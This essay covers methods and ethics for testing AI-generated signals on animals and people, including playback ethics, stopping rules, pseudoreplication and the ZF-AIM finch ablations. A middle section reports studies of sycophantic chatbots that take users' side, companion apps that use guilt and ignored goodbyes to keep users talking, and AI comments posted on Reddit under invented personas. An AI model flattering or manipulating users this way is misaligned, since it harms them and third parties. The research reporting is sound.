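The most developed rules for this kind of work come from the More-Than-Human Life (MOTH) Program at New York University's law school. Its PEPP Framework (Prepare, Engage, Prevent, Protect) appeared in November 2025 and contains twelve principles, according to the program's *Nonhuman Animal Communication Technologies*. OpenGlobalRights' *Listening to the more-than-human world* describes three principles from an earlier draft that apply directly to trials. The precautionary principle bars operators from using the technology where it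 threatens serious or irreversible harm to an animal, a group or an ecosystem, even if the science is uncertain. The best-interests principle, borrowed from children's rights law, requires operators to identify the animals' physical, psychological and communal interests, and to change or halt a plan that puts those interests at risk. The autonomy principle makes participation voluntary, so operators must stop when an animal seems distressed or unwilling.

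These principles shift the burden of proof to whoever introduces a risk, according to Bioneers' *Listening Is Not Neutral*, a summary of the PEPP report. The summary adds that the report does not call for a halt to research. Compliance is voluntary. When the draft appeared, according to OpenGlobalRights, the only oversight came from institutional committees that review animal research, and a company selling a call generator to tourists might never have to undergo such a review.

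The precautionary principle is hard to apply because someone has to decide when a possible harm counts as a threat. If every harm that can't be ruled out counts, the principle forbids playing any uninterpreted call to a wild animal, and nobody can gather the evidence that would show the call to be safe. The principle adds nothing if only demonstrated harms count. A sensible reading would require stronger evidence of safety when the operator can't undo the harm. If an animal wastes five minutes singing in response to a playback, the harm ends with the playback, so a plausible benefit can justify it. A new song may stay in a wild population permanently, so the operator should have positive evidence that it won't spread.

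Ryan and Bossert (2024), in *Dr. Doolittle uses AI*, support using AI to decode whale calls but object to sending calls back. They argue that nobody knows what the calls mean, and that a confusing sound might distress whales, separate them from their pod or even strand them. It might also alter the sounds whales rely on to live cooperatively. They present these harms as possibilities and cite no playback that stranded a whale. Their case rests on how severe the harm could be and on how much conservationists can achieve by listening alone. For example, an alert system in the Salish Sea, on the Pacific coast of North America, listens for killer whales so that ships can avoid them.

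Their line works better for finding whales than for decoding their calls, because a ship can steer away from a call without anyone knowing what it means. Recordings may show that whales make a certain sound before they dive, but that does not establish whether other whales treat it as an invitation, a warning or nothing at all. As Yovel and Rechavi argued, researchers need controlled experiments to check what an algorithm finds, and in practice those usually involve playback. Decoding whale calls without ever playing them is therefore less certain.

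*You aren't ready to receive their wisdom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more radical proposal that humanity should delay contact with whales instead of speeding it up. It argues that whalers could use the data and models that research groups share openly, and that no international body can reliably stop whaling. It also argues that contact might change whale culture irreversibly, comparing this to the danger from which Brazil protects about a hundred uncontacted peoples by forbidding contact. Delay makes most sense if the careful groups also lead the field, since their restraint would then slow everyone. If others would soon build the same tools anyway, delay could leave the first contact to people who take less care. Keeping data and models private during a trial would address the risk from whalers without requiring any group to stop its research.

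Playback can benefit animals. Harris and Haskell describe an earlier project in which Ward and Schlossberg played the song of the black-capped vireo, an imperilled songbird, for six and a half hours a day over three and a half months. Vireos settled in vacant territories and nested successfully, and their numbers seemed to rise. The project played almost 700 hours of song, whereas 12 minutes at most were enough to affect the chickadees' paternity. Evidently, the harm a playback does depends less on its length than on what the signal means to the receiver and when it arrives.

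Blanket bans can also be wrong. Harris and Haskell note that several organisations had declared birdwatchers' use of playback harmful, and some authorities had restricted it, before any peer-reviewed study had examined its effects on birds. Wild Animal Initiative suggests that people might one day improve animals' welfare by warning them of hazards or directing them to medical care, but nobody can do this yet, so this possible benefit cannot justify a risky trial today.

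The Earth Species Project, whose own director warned of misuse, has taken an intermediate position. Its *ESP Technical Roadmap* commits the organization to running playback experiments only with biologists. To avoid altering cultures, it plans to focus on captive populations and on populations that do not learn their calls socially. That would rule out broadcasts to wild humpbacks but allow the experiments on laboratory finches. These limits protect well against cultural spread, but they do not protect the animals from distress. If anything, captivity makes distress worse, because a caged bird cannot fly away from a loudspeaker.

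### Advice that harms someone else, and farewells that keep people talking

Experiments with chatbots give clearer evidence of side effects, because researchers can randomly assign people to different replies and ask what they intend to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) by Cheng and colleagues reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response to it. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot. Some participants got a sycophantic AI, which took their side, and others got one that did not.

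People who dealt with the sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the conflict and more certain that they were right. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that tuned its chatbot on ratings and return visits would therefore strengthen the harmful behaviour. The version *Science* published in 2026 adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people, and reaches the same conclusion.

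The person most likely to suffer is the other party to the quarrel, who may never have used the chatbot. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that the sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention that person or address their point of view. This omission is a plausible cause of the harm, though the experiments did not isolate its effect. The experiments also measured intentions after a single session, and some people who refuse to apologise are in the right. An operator could still test for this harm quite cheaply by asking users, and where possible the people they quarrelled with, a fortnight later whether they had made up.

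The researchers found the effects across a broad population and concluded that anyone could be susceptible, so screening out vulnerable users would not solve the problem. An operator should still analyse vulnerable groups separately, because an effect that is mild on average may be severe for some people.

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, show how a trained response can itself be a warning sign. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent an ordinary goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would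 suffer if abandoned. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

More than a third of the replies used at least one tactic. The researchers then tested such farewells on about 3,300 American adults, and the most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye up to 14-fold. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. In a typical engagement log, an angry reply would count as a success. An operator can avoid this by recording messages sent after a goodbye as a possible harm instead of adding them to the engagement total. The audit does not establish whether the apps' makers wrote the tactics deliberately or the chatbots picked them up in training.

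### Consent to a message that nobody can fully explain

People can refuse a trial only if they know about it. In January 2012, researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week without telling them, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer posts of either kind wrote slightly fewer words of that kind themselves, a difference of around one word in a thousand.

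The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. After a public outcry, the journal that published the study expressed concern that users might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. The small average effect is a poor defence, because it does not show how the change affected the most vulnerable users. The team counted emotional words in posts, so it may have missed users who became distressed and stopped posting.

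The University of Zurich experiment that came to light in April 2025 was more intrusive. Over about four months, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and some drew on personal traits that a model had inferred from the recipient's earlier posts. The researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it, and that telling people would have made the study unfeasible. After the forum's moderators complained, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

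Checking the comments for harmful content could not make up for the missing consent, because part of the harm came from the deception itself. That harm also reached bystanders who believed the invented stories. The argument about feasibility deserves more weight, but researchers can often limit how much participants' knowledge distorts the results without hiding the whole experiment. They can tell volunteers that some of them will receive AI-written arguments over the next month, without saying who will, and explain everything afterwards. A drawback is that the volunteers may not be typical users, but the operator can measure how much they differ from users in general.

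Operators who don't know why their messages work cannot fully inform participants, but they can disclose the behaviour they trained the system to produce, the effect they hope for, the harms they are watching for and how to leave the trial. For example, a user might agree to "a chatbot we tuned to make people return, whose effect on your other relationships we don't know". Offering such an honest description also lets the operator find out, before exposing anyone, if few people would agree to take part.

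Animals cannot consent to a trial, but researchers can place the loudspeaker so that an animal can easily move out of earshot, and avoid following it if it does. This is a weak substitute for consent, because a nesting bird cannot leave without abandoning its eggs, and a family that hears the call of a dead relative may stay because it is distressed.

### Limits to set before the first exposure

An operator who decides to go ahead should begin with the lowest exposure that can still answer the question. Tests that expose nobody, such as classifier scores and reviews of text, should come first. The trial should then use as few receivers as possible, for as short a time as possible and at the least sensitive time of year. The chickadee study had to run in the fertile period because it was about mating, but a trial that only tested whether chickadees answer a synthetic song could run in another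 season. The trial should still include enough receivers, because exposing ten birds to an experiment that needed forty puts those ten at risk without answering the question.

The operator next decides which harms to measure and in whom. The tern trial should cover the resident pairs near the loudspeaker and any predators that the calls attract. A chatbot trial should cover users who are lonely, young or in crisis, as well as people close to users. The operator also needs to measure the same outcomes in a comparison group, because some nests fail and some friendships end without exposure to the signals.

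Someone other than the person running the system should watch the receivers and have the authority to stop the trial. The observers who noted the humpback Twain's apparent agitation, for example, should have been able to cut the sound themselves. The observer should see more than the trained response and should not depend on the trial's success for a salary or a publication. When a system sends messages to thousands of people, nobody can watch them all, so the operator needs automatic alerts for complaints, abrupt departures and signs of crisis, and a named person who can switch the system off at any hour.

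That person needs a stopping rule written in advance, because almost everyone is inclined to continue a promising trial. Suppose that 20 resident pairs nest within earshot of the tern calls, that 5% of pairs abandon their nests in an ordinary season, and that the operator decides to stop as soon as three pairs have abandoned. The table gives the chance of reaching three by the end of the season, assuming that pairs abandon independently of one another.

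| True rate of abandonment with the calls | Chance that the rule stops the trial |
|---|---|
| 5% (the calls do no harm) | 8% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 25% | 91% |

The rule would very probably catch a fivefold increase, but would miss a doubling about two times out of three. Stopping at two abandonments would catch more harm, but would end a harmless trial 26% of the time. The operator has to choose between these errors before seeing any data. Checking the nests every day does not raise the rate of false alarms, since the table already covers the whole season. An operator who ran a fresh significance test every day and stopped at the first positive result would get many more false alarms. These error rates also assume that nests are abandoned independently, but one fox could empty three in a night. Monitoring nests out of earshot would help to show whether a fox was the cause.

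Waiting for a third case is unacceptable when the harm is very serious. A single suicide attempt by a participant should pause a chatbot trial until an independent clinician has reviewed the attempt, even though the chatbot may have had nothing to do with it. A stopping rule also gives little protection against harm that continues after the signal stops. By the time the Kent Island researchers could hear that a young sparrow had permanently learned a new song, switching off the loudspeakers would not have undone the learning.

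### What remains possible after a trial without harm

Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true probability of harm is *p* for each person, and people are independent, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

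If no one in a trial of n people is seriously harmed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious harm is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 people the limit is about 0.3%. A system that seriously harmed 0.3% of its users would still produce no cases in about one in twenty trials of this size. Among a million users, the same rate would mean 3,000 people seriously harmed. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the operator would need a trial of about 30,000 people with no cases.

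The same calculation applies to the animal studies. All 34 Kent Island sparrows that learned new songs held territories, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of around 8%. The calculation also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 chatbot users were in crisis, the limit for people like them is about 6%, even if the overall figure is much lower.

The limit also assumes that the operator notices every case. If the trial detects only half of them, perhaps because people who are harmed stop answering surveys, the limit doubles to 0.6%. If the 1,000 observations are conversations with only 50 people, the limit should be calculated from a sample size nearer 50. A one-week trial also can't rule out dependence that builds over several weeks. For harms that are common anyway, such as loneliness, the operator will never see zero cases and must instead test whether the system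 increases the harm, relative to a comparison, by more than a margin fixed in advance.

The rule of three also helps an operator decide how fast to expand. Suppose *n* people have used the system without harm and the operator admits *kn* more. At the highest rate of harm still compatible with the first group's results, the system would harm about 3/*n* × *kn* = 3*k* of the newcomers. At that rate, doubling the total number of users (*k* = 1) would harm about 3 newcomers, increasing it tenfold (*k* = 9) about 27, and going straight from 1,000 users to a million (*k* = 999) about 3,000. Expanding in smaller steps, and waiting at each one for slow harms to appear, gives the operator a chance to stop after the first few cases.

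## Choosing comparison signals and enough independent examples

An operator who plays a call and sees whales approach does not know whether they would have approached anyway, or whether another sound would have drawn them just as well. Comparison signals help answer these questions, each by testing a different explanation. A trial also needs many examples of each kind of signal, because any single recording or message may be unusual. Biologists often used too few examples in playback experiments, and people who test language models often make the same mistake.

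### What each comparison rules out

An early experiment with southern right whales used an unusually wide range of comparison sounds. *Studying Marine Mammal Cognition in the Wild* (Deecke, 2006) describes how Clark and Clark waited until a whale or small group had passed an underwater loudspeaker and was swimming away before they played a sound. When the whales heard right whale calls, they turned back and called more. They kept going when they heard water noise, artificial sounds of similar frequency or humpback whales, so they were probably not responding to the equipment, to any sound in that frequency range or to whale sounds in general. A human imitation of a right whale call also brought whales back, but the researchers broadcast it only once.

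| Comparison for animals | Counterpart for people | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, with the equipment running | No message | Receivers would have done the same anyway |
| Noise matched for loudness and length | Neutral text of equal length | Any sound or message would do |
| Another species' call | A persuasive message about something else | Any call or appeal would do |
| A natural recording | A human-written message | The AI adds nothing, or its artefacts cause the response |
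| Calls from the previous generator | The previous model's output | The latest training changed nothing |
| The same signals, replayed without regard to the receiver | Messages chosen and timed for someone else | Adapting to the receiver makes no difference |

The right comparison depends on the question. To test whether killer whales alert seals by calling, Deecke recommends comparing their calls with recordings made when killer whales were present but silent. To test whether seals recognise the calls, he suggests using a harmless sound of similar frequency, such as humpback social sounds. Both comparisons should keep the boat, the crew and the running loudspeaker, because an animal may react to any of them. Likewise, people who receive no message should still fill in the same surveys, since a weekly question about loneliness could lead someone to ring a friend.

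A comparison that seems sufficient may still leave more than one explanation open. In 1971, Fish and Vania reported playing killer whale calls to keep belugas away from young salmon in an Alaskan river. The belugas strongly avoided the calls but hardly reacted to noise or music, which suggests that they recognised a predator. However, they had also responded to two preliminary broadcasts of pulsed tones, so they may not have taken the calls for killer whales. The salmon managers only wanted the belugas to leave, but anyone trying to predict which other sounds would work would need to know why they left.

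Which animals respond can be as informative as how many do. Parks played northern right whales the sounds of socially active groups of their own species and of southern right whales. The two sounds attracted about the same number of whales. But every identified whale that approached the northern sounds was male, while the southern sounds also attracted females and juveniles. The males were presumably looking for a mate, and the whales that approached the southern sounds may have been curious about something new. An operator who only counted approaches would have concluded that the two sounds had the same effect.

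Comparison signals should also match the test signal in everything except the feature of interest. Gannon and colleagues found that bottlenose dolphins turned towards the sounds of fish more than towards those of snapping shrimp. But they had recorded the shrimp locally and the fish in various places, so the novelty of the fish sounds could explain part of the difference. Similarly, if a charity compares 200-word appeals written by its AI with 80-word appeals written by its staff, length could explain part of any difference in response. The charity should also label both kinds of appeal the same way, because people may respond differently to text they believe an AI wrote.

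An AI-generated signal may outperform a human-written message only because the human wrote badly, so the operator should compare it with messages from several competent writers. Comparing a new model with its predecessor isolates the effect of the latest training, but it can miss harm that both models cause.

Systems that adapt to their receivers need the replay comparison. For an app that chooses when to send encouragement, the operator could send some users the messages the app had picked for similar users, at the same times. Both groups would get the same mix of messages and times, but only the original users' messages would depend on their own behaviour. This works less well for a chatbot, because replies to someone else's questions would make no sense.

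### Kroodsma's flawed warbler experiment

In *Design of Song Playback Experiments* (1986), the ornithologist Donald Kroodsma invented a flawed experiment to critique, combining features of several then-recent studies. The experiment tests whether male blue-winged warblers distinguish local from foreign songs of each of the two types they sing. Type I songs sound much the same everywhere, while type II songs vary from place to place.

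He records one song of each type in Amherst, Massachusetts, and one of each in Millbrook, New York. He then plays local and foreign songs alternately from two loudspeakers 20 metres apart and notes where the resident male goes. In May, he runs 20 trials on 10 males and finds a difference for type II (P = 0.05). In another 20 trials on the same males, which run into June, he finds none for type I (P = 0.50). He concludes that the warblers recognise dialects in type II songs but not in type I, which is nearly the title of a paper Kroodsma co-wrote in 1984.

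The researcher knows which loudspeaker is playing which song, and he estimates the bird's position by eye, so his hopes may bias his estimates. Kroodsma's remedy is blind scoring, in which an assistant who doesn't know the hypothesis calls out the position. Raters who score chatbot conversations for signs of distress should likewise not know which model produced them. If the formatting would reveal the model, the operator should standardise it before the raters see the text.

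The order of the trials can also affect the results. By June the males may have lost interest in telling songs apart, or grown used to the loudspeakers. Kroodsma suggests testing each male with both types on successive mornings, with half the males hearing type I first. Choosing that half at random also prevents the researcher from unconsciously giving the liveliest birds a particular order. With people, putting each person in only one condition is often safer, because a week with a flattering chatbot may change how they judge the next chatbot. Receivers can also influence one another, so Kroodsma advises against testing neighbouring males on the same day.

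The researcher also keeps adding trials until the result is significant. Kroodsma would instead set the sample size at the start, or early on with a valid statistical method.

The 20 trials are also not independent, because each male was tested twice and both results partly reflect his temperament. The sample is therefore 10 birds. More seriously, a single recording represents every type II song in Amherst, and another represents every one in Millbrook. If the Millbrook recording is faint or has a noisy background, all 10 males may ignore it for that reason. Treating the 20 trials as independent evidence about dialects is therefore pseudoreplication, since they can show only that males respond differently to these two recordings.

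Kroodsma recommends using a different recording for every trial if possible, and at least four or five recordings for 20 trials. He also recommends repeating the experiment in Millbrook. If Amherst songs are more provocative, Millbrook males will also respond more strongly to them, but if males recognise their own dialect, Millbrook males will respond more strongly to Millbrook songs. Studies of whether mothers recognise their young can use the same design, with each pup's call as the test signal for its own mother and a comparison signal for the others. An operator can test personalised messages the same way, by showing each message both to the person it was intended for and to someone else.

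### Checking that receivers perceived the signal

As with the 15 archived whups, a lack of response is hard to interpret without a positive control, a signal already known to produce a response. Gannon's team used dolphin whistles as the positive control when it tested the fish sounds.

The equipment also needs checking against the receiver's senses. Deecke recommends re-recording some of the broadcast sounds and analysing what the loudspeaker actually produced. Screens are harder to get right. Chouinard-Thuly, Gierszewski and colleagues, in *Technical and conceptual considerations for using animated stimuli*, point out that ordinary screens mix red, green and blue light to suit human eyes, and cannot show the ultraviolet patterns that many animals see. An image that looks grey to us may look tinted to some animals. Even when an animal can see the display, it may not be looking at it, and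 tracking its gaze can help establish whether it is.

When the recipients are people, the operator can record whether a message arrived and whether it was opened, but should keep those who left it unopened in the comparison. People who open a charity's emails are probably keener to give in the first place. Suppose that 40% of recipients open an appeal, and that it makes those people 10 percentage points more likely to donate. The donation rate among everyone who was sent the appeal will be 4 percentage points higher than in a randomly chosen group that was sent nothing, which is a fair comparison. Dividing 4 by 0.4 recovers the 10-point effect on those who opened it, as long as an unopened appeal has no effect.

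### What too few exemplars did to published results

For three decades, Kroodsma's warning about exemplars rested mainly on statistical reasoning. Parker, Greig and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Subspecies status and methods explain strength of response*, using 57 playback studies of how territorial songbirds respond to local and foreign songs of their own species. They classed an experiment as severely pseudoreplicated if it used at most one recording for every four otherwise independent trials.

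Effects from these experiments had 2.49 times the variance of effects from experiments without pseudoreplication (95% confidence interval 1.77 to 3.44), or about 1.6 times the standard deviation. Effects from moderately pseudoreplicated experiments were no more variable than those from properly replicated ones. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the test treated 379 effects as independent when many came from the same study, which is itself a kind of pseudoreplication. The larger variance is still what statistical theory predicts.

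Birds responded more strongly to local songs, and the average effect hardly changed across the three analyses. On a scale based on the correlation coefficient, it was 0.32 when the researchers counted trials, 0.31 when they counted recordings, and 0.30 when they excluded the severely pseudoreplicated experiments. Unusually provocative recordings in some studies presumably offset dull ones in others. This is reassuring for biologists who can combine 57 studies, but an operator with a single trial has no other results to offset the errors in it.

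Selective reporting, by contrast, seems to have inflated the results. Studies that omitted some results reported effects about 0.27 larger than studies that reported everything, a gap nearly as large as the average effect. The estimate is uncertain (0.03 to 0.51), and in two alternative analyses the gap was about 0.2 and not quite significant. Even so, an operator should report every outcome named in the written prediction, including those that did not improve.

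Pseudoreplication was also common beyond songbirds. Of the 42 field playback studies of marine mammals that Deecke could classify, 25 (60%) were pseudoreplicated. A 2001 survey by Kroodsma and colleagues had found the problem in 75% of studies of land animals. Of the 17 marine studies without it, 15 were in areas where it rarely arises, such as tests of whether mothers recognise their young, which require a different recording for each mother anyway. Clark and Clark's right whale experiment, despite its careful comparisons, was pseudoreplicated because it used one playback sequence for each kind of sound. Like the exchange with Twain, it shows only how whales responded to particular recordings.

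Joining several recordings into one long sequence does not solve the problem, because one strange call could still produce the whole response. Deecke advises researchers who have only a few sequences to average the responses to each one and use the number of sequences as the sample size.

Whitehouse, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudoreplication in Primate Communication Research*, found pseudoreplication in 38.6% of papers published up to 2008 and in 23.0% of those published from 2009 to 2020. These papers included observational studies, and the rate among experiments alone did not change significantly. In the later period, the rate was roughly 10% in papers that used multilevel models and 30% in the rest. These models can estimate the variation between individuals or signals separately from other variation. They probably helped, although researchers who use them may also be more careful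 in other ways.

Researchers can only find out whether all recordings of a kind have the same effect by testing several. If they all did, one recording would be enough, and Schank and Koehnle are right about that. Whitehouse and colleagues cite their argument that non-independent data are not always a problem and that critics should judge each experiment on its merits.

### How many signals a trial needs

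The number of signals that a trial needs depends on how much their effects vary. Suppose that each receiver gets one signal and that the operator divides the receivers equally among the signals. Let *S* be the variance between signals in the average response they produce, and *E* the remaining variance between receivers. For a condition with *k* signals and *n* receivers:

variance of the condition's mean = *S*/*k* + *E*/*n*

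Adding receivers reduces only the second term. For example, if *S* = 0.1 and *E* = 0.9, the choice of signal accounts for a tenth of the total variance. With 1,000 receivers and one signal in each of two conditions, the variance of each mean is 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009. The standard error of the difference between the two means is the square root of twice that variance, or 0.45. With the same number of receivers but 50 signals per condition, the variance of each mean is 0.002 + 0.0009 = 0.0029, and the standard error of the difference is 0.08.

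| Signals per condition | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 (a different one for each receiver) | 0.04 |

These figures are in standard deviations of the response, so a standard error of 0.45 would obscure most of the effects an operator might hope to find. With only one signal per condition, the standard error would still be 0.45 even if the operator recruited a million people for each condition.

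An analyst who ignored the variation between signals would calculate a standard error of 0.04 from the same data and call any difference larger than about 0.08 significant. If the two kinds of signal were equally effective on average, a trial with one signal of each kind would still produce a "significant" difference about 85% of the time. No statistical model can correct this afterwards, because a trial with one signal of each kind provides no way to separate the difference between the two signals from the difference between the two kinds.

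In many experiments each person sees several signals. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) addresses this case, using the example of studies that show participants pictures of particular Black and white people and draw conclusions about race. Researchers usually treated the participants as a sample from a larger population but rarely did the same for the pictures. The paper shows that ignoring either source of variation can seriously bias the results. It recommends a mixed model, which separates the effect of the condition from the differences between participants and between pictures. Showing each person more pictures reduces the noise from individual people, but reducing the noise from the choice of pictures requires a wider range of pictures.

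Variation between signals does not always matter. A charity that plans to send everyone the same appeal can test that appeal on 1,000 people and leave *S* out of the calculation. But it cannot conclude from this test that emotional appeals in general raise more money. As Wolsiefer explains, results from an analysis that ignores variation between stimuli apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

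### Prompts, replies and models as exemplars

Language models make it easy to collect thousands of observations that contain very few independent examples. A model usually produces a different reply each time it is given the same prompt, so each reply is one example of what the model might have written. Each prompt is likewise one example of the many ways someone could have asked.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each of these matters. The researchers gave 12 models 10 versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and sampled each combination 100 times. They counted the ideas and used an automated system to score their originality.

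| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeated sampling from the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

Most of the remaining variation arose because some prompts suited some models better than others. With only one reply to each prompt, a researcher could easily mistake a third of the variation in the number of ideas for an effect of the prompt or the model. The percentages may not hold for other tasks, since they come from a task about one object, a plastic bottle. They also measure variation in the text, not in its effect on readers, so an operator who needs a value for *S* should estimate it from a pilot trial with real receivers.

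What counts as an independent example depends on the claim. For a claim about one model's answers to one prompt, the operator can sample many replies. A claim about the model in general also requires many prompts, and a claim that training on approval makes chatbots manipulative requires several separately trained models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly warns that, in psychological research, repeated replies from one model are not independent in the way that answers from different people are.

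A trial in which a chatbot writes a new reply for each of a million users still tests only one version of the model, usually with the same hidden instructions from its operator. The result applies to that configuration, and after an update the operator has a new system to test.

Language models also make it easier to produce enough signals, since they can write hundreds of messages in minutes. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that experiments on persuasion have often shown every participant the same article or advertisement. To test whether a warmer tone brings users back, an operator could generate 50 pairs of messages on different subjects, each with a warm and a neutral version, and assign them to users at random. Fifty paraphrases of one message would be much less useful, since they would share its argument and any quirks.

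### Testing synthetic signals against natural ones

Synthetic signals allow experiments that natural ones do not. *What artifice can and cannot tell us about animal behavior* (Powell and Rosenthal, 2017) explains that researchers can change one feature while holding the others constant, present exactly the same signal years later, or create signals that no longer exist in nature. For example, biologists have played túngara frogs reconstructions of calls that the frogs' ancestors may have made. Researchers can also specify a population of signals, such as calls whose pitch has a given mean and spread, and draw as many as they need.

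A synthetic signal can still depend on a single exemplar. Powell and Rosenthal admit that many of their own animated fish used individual photographs for the skin and a single path for the movement. Such fish might represent the population well in body size but depend on one animal for everything else. Averaging does not help much. Chouinard-Thuly and colleagues point out that a virtual fish with average measurements is still one stimulus, and that a shoal of identical fish would look very odd to a real one. They recommend generating animals that vary at random within the natural range.

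An AI generator's calls may all contain the same faint hum or clipped ending, even if they otherwise vary. Testing more of them would not average out such a flaw. To detect it, the operator could compare responses to natural recordings, the same recordings run through the generator's audio processing, and newly generated calls. If the processed recordings produce a weaker response than the originals, the processing is at least part of the problem. If only the generated calls produce a weaker response, the problem lies in what the model composes.

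The signals being compared have to be of the same kind. Powell and Rosenthal would test an animation of a blue male fish against a live blue male, not a male of another colour. Likewise, an AI-written apology should be compared with human apologies, not sales letters. Synthetic túngara frog calls do well in this kind of comparison. Researchers described a call with 12 numbers, and females responded to the synthetic version as they did to natural recordings. A method that works for one species or response may not work for another, so Powell and Rosenthal also recommend checking behaviour in several settings and, where possible, against what animals do in the wild. In small freshwater fish, for instance, researchers have compared the time a female spends near a male with her actual choice of mate.

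A generated call may also produce a stronger response than any natural recording, which could mean that the model has exaggerated something. Deecke warns that excessive loudness alone can create an unnatural stimulus and an unrealistic response. Matching the generated and natural calls for loudness and length is a simple first check. If the generated calls still produce the stronger response, the operator knows that some other feature is responsible, but not which one.

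## Finding which features of the signal receivers respond to

If a generated call matches natural ones in loudness and length but receivers respond to it more strongly, some other feature must cause the difference. The operator can look for that feature without translating the call. They can switch off parts of the system during a live exchange, test which signals receivers treat as the same, or search the generator for features that might matter and then test those on receivers. When the receivers are people, the operator can also vary the wording of messages at random.

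### Removing parts of a live exchange

A fixed recording plays on a set schedule, so it may start before the bird has called or overlap the bird's call. It therefore cannot show whether the timing of a reply matters to the bird. In interactive playback, the system detects the bird's call before replying, and researchers can change how it replies while keeping everything else the same.

James and colleagues needed to know what a normal exchange looks like before they could judge ZF-AIM, the model that trades calls with live zebra finches. They collected more than 1,000 hours of vocal exchanges between female finches, containing over 1.5 million calls according to an earlier version of their paper. When one female called more, the other tended to as well, and the acoustic structure of their calls also varied together. The birds changed their calls rapidly during an exchange and answered some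 calls more readily than others.

The changes in acoustic structure were surprising because these calls are innate. The Max Planck Society's *A familiar voice shapes how zebra finches hear and respond* describes contact calls as fixed from birth and only the timing of replies as flexible. Both accounts may be right, since a bird could lengthen or soften an innate call without learning a new one. But an operator who assumed the calls were completely fixed would have measured only the timing of replies and missed much of what James and colleagues found.

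The researchers then let birds exchange calls with ZF-AIM and compared this with playbacks that did not respond to the bird. The birds' calling and flexibility resembled those of natural exchanges in key respects with ZF-AIM, but not with the playbacks. This was probably a difference of degree, because the first version of the paper describes aspects of the interaction as "reduced" and Mo also reports that some of the birds' adjustments were less marked.

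This comparison shows that ZF-AIM as a whole works better than a recording. It doesn't show which part is responsible, because ZF-AIM both chooses when to call and composes what it plays. To find out, the researchers used ablation, which means removing or fixing one feature of a system to see how the response changes.

James and colleagues changed their account of the ablations as they revised the paper. The first version, *Zebra finch females flexibly communicate with each other* (2026), reported removing only the acoustic flexibility of their model, ZF-AIM. The model still responded to the birds, but aspects of the natural interaction suffered. The second version, *AI-powered playbacks engage in flexible vocal interactions with zebra finches*, reported that predictive timing was sufficient to keep a bird answering. Call structure was necessary for acoustic flexibility, so birds adjusted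 their own calls less naturally without it. The latest version states only that timing and structure "differentially contribute" to natural interactions.

The latest wording is the safest to rely on, because claims that a feature is "necessary" or "sufficient" require strong evidence. To show that timing is sufficient, researchers need to compare a version of the model that has only natural timing with both the intact model and a version that has neither natural timing nor structure. To show that structure is necessary, they need to remove it from the intact model and rule out that another feature could have replaced it.

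In all three versions, which features matter depends on which response is measured. An operator who counted only replies in the second version would have concluded that the sound of the calls hardly mattered, but one who measured how the birds varied their own calls would have concluded that it mattered a great deal. The same could easily happen with a companion app. Good timing might be enough to bring users back, while the content of the messages might determine whether they feel better afterwards.

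Ablation can mislead when removing one feature also changes another. For example, if researchers remove acoustic flexibility by making the model repeat one call, the bird hears a partner that no longer adjusts to it and is also monotonous. A better version would play the same varied calls in shuffled order, which would keep the variety and remove only the link between each call and what the bird had just done. Researchers can treat timing the same way by shuffling the gaps between calls.

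Altering the structure of a call could also make it sound like a different bird. According to the Max Planck Society, zebra finches reply faster, more often and with more consistent timing to a familiar bird. If a model sounds like a cage-mate and its ablated version sounds like a stranger, the bird may reply less for that reason alone. Researchers could check by running both versions in a familiar voice and again in an unfamiliar one.

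Researchers can also alter the link between two live animals instead of replacing one of them with a machine. *A system for controlling vocal communication networks* describes experiments that housed zebra finches in separate sound-isolated chambers and controlled electronically which birds could hear which. In one experiment the birds could still see each other through windows, which helps to separate the effect of hearing a companion from the effect of seeing it. Every call in such an experiment comes from a real bird, so flaws in a generator cannot explain the result. A company could similarly have human staff write its support messages and delay some of them at random, so that any difference would come from the delay.

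Earlier versions of the ZF-AIM paper also describe a test without birds, in which two copies of the model called to each other and reproduced patterns seen in natural exchanges. This is a useful check that the model has learned the patterns, but because both copies share the same errors, it would not reveal that they ignore a feature that matters to finches.

### What ZF-AIM does not settle

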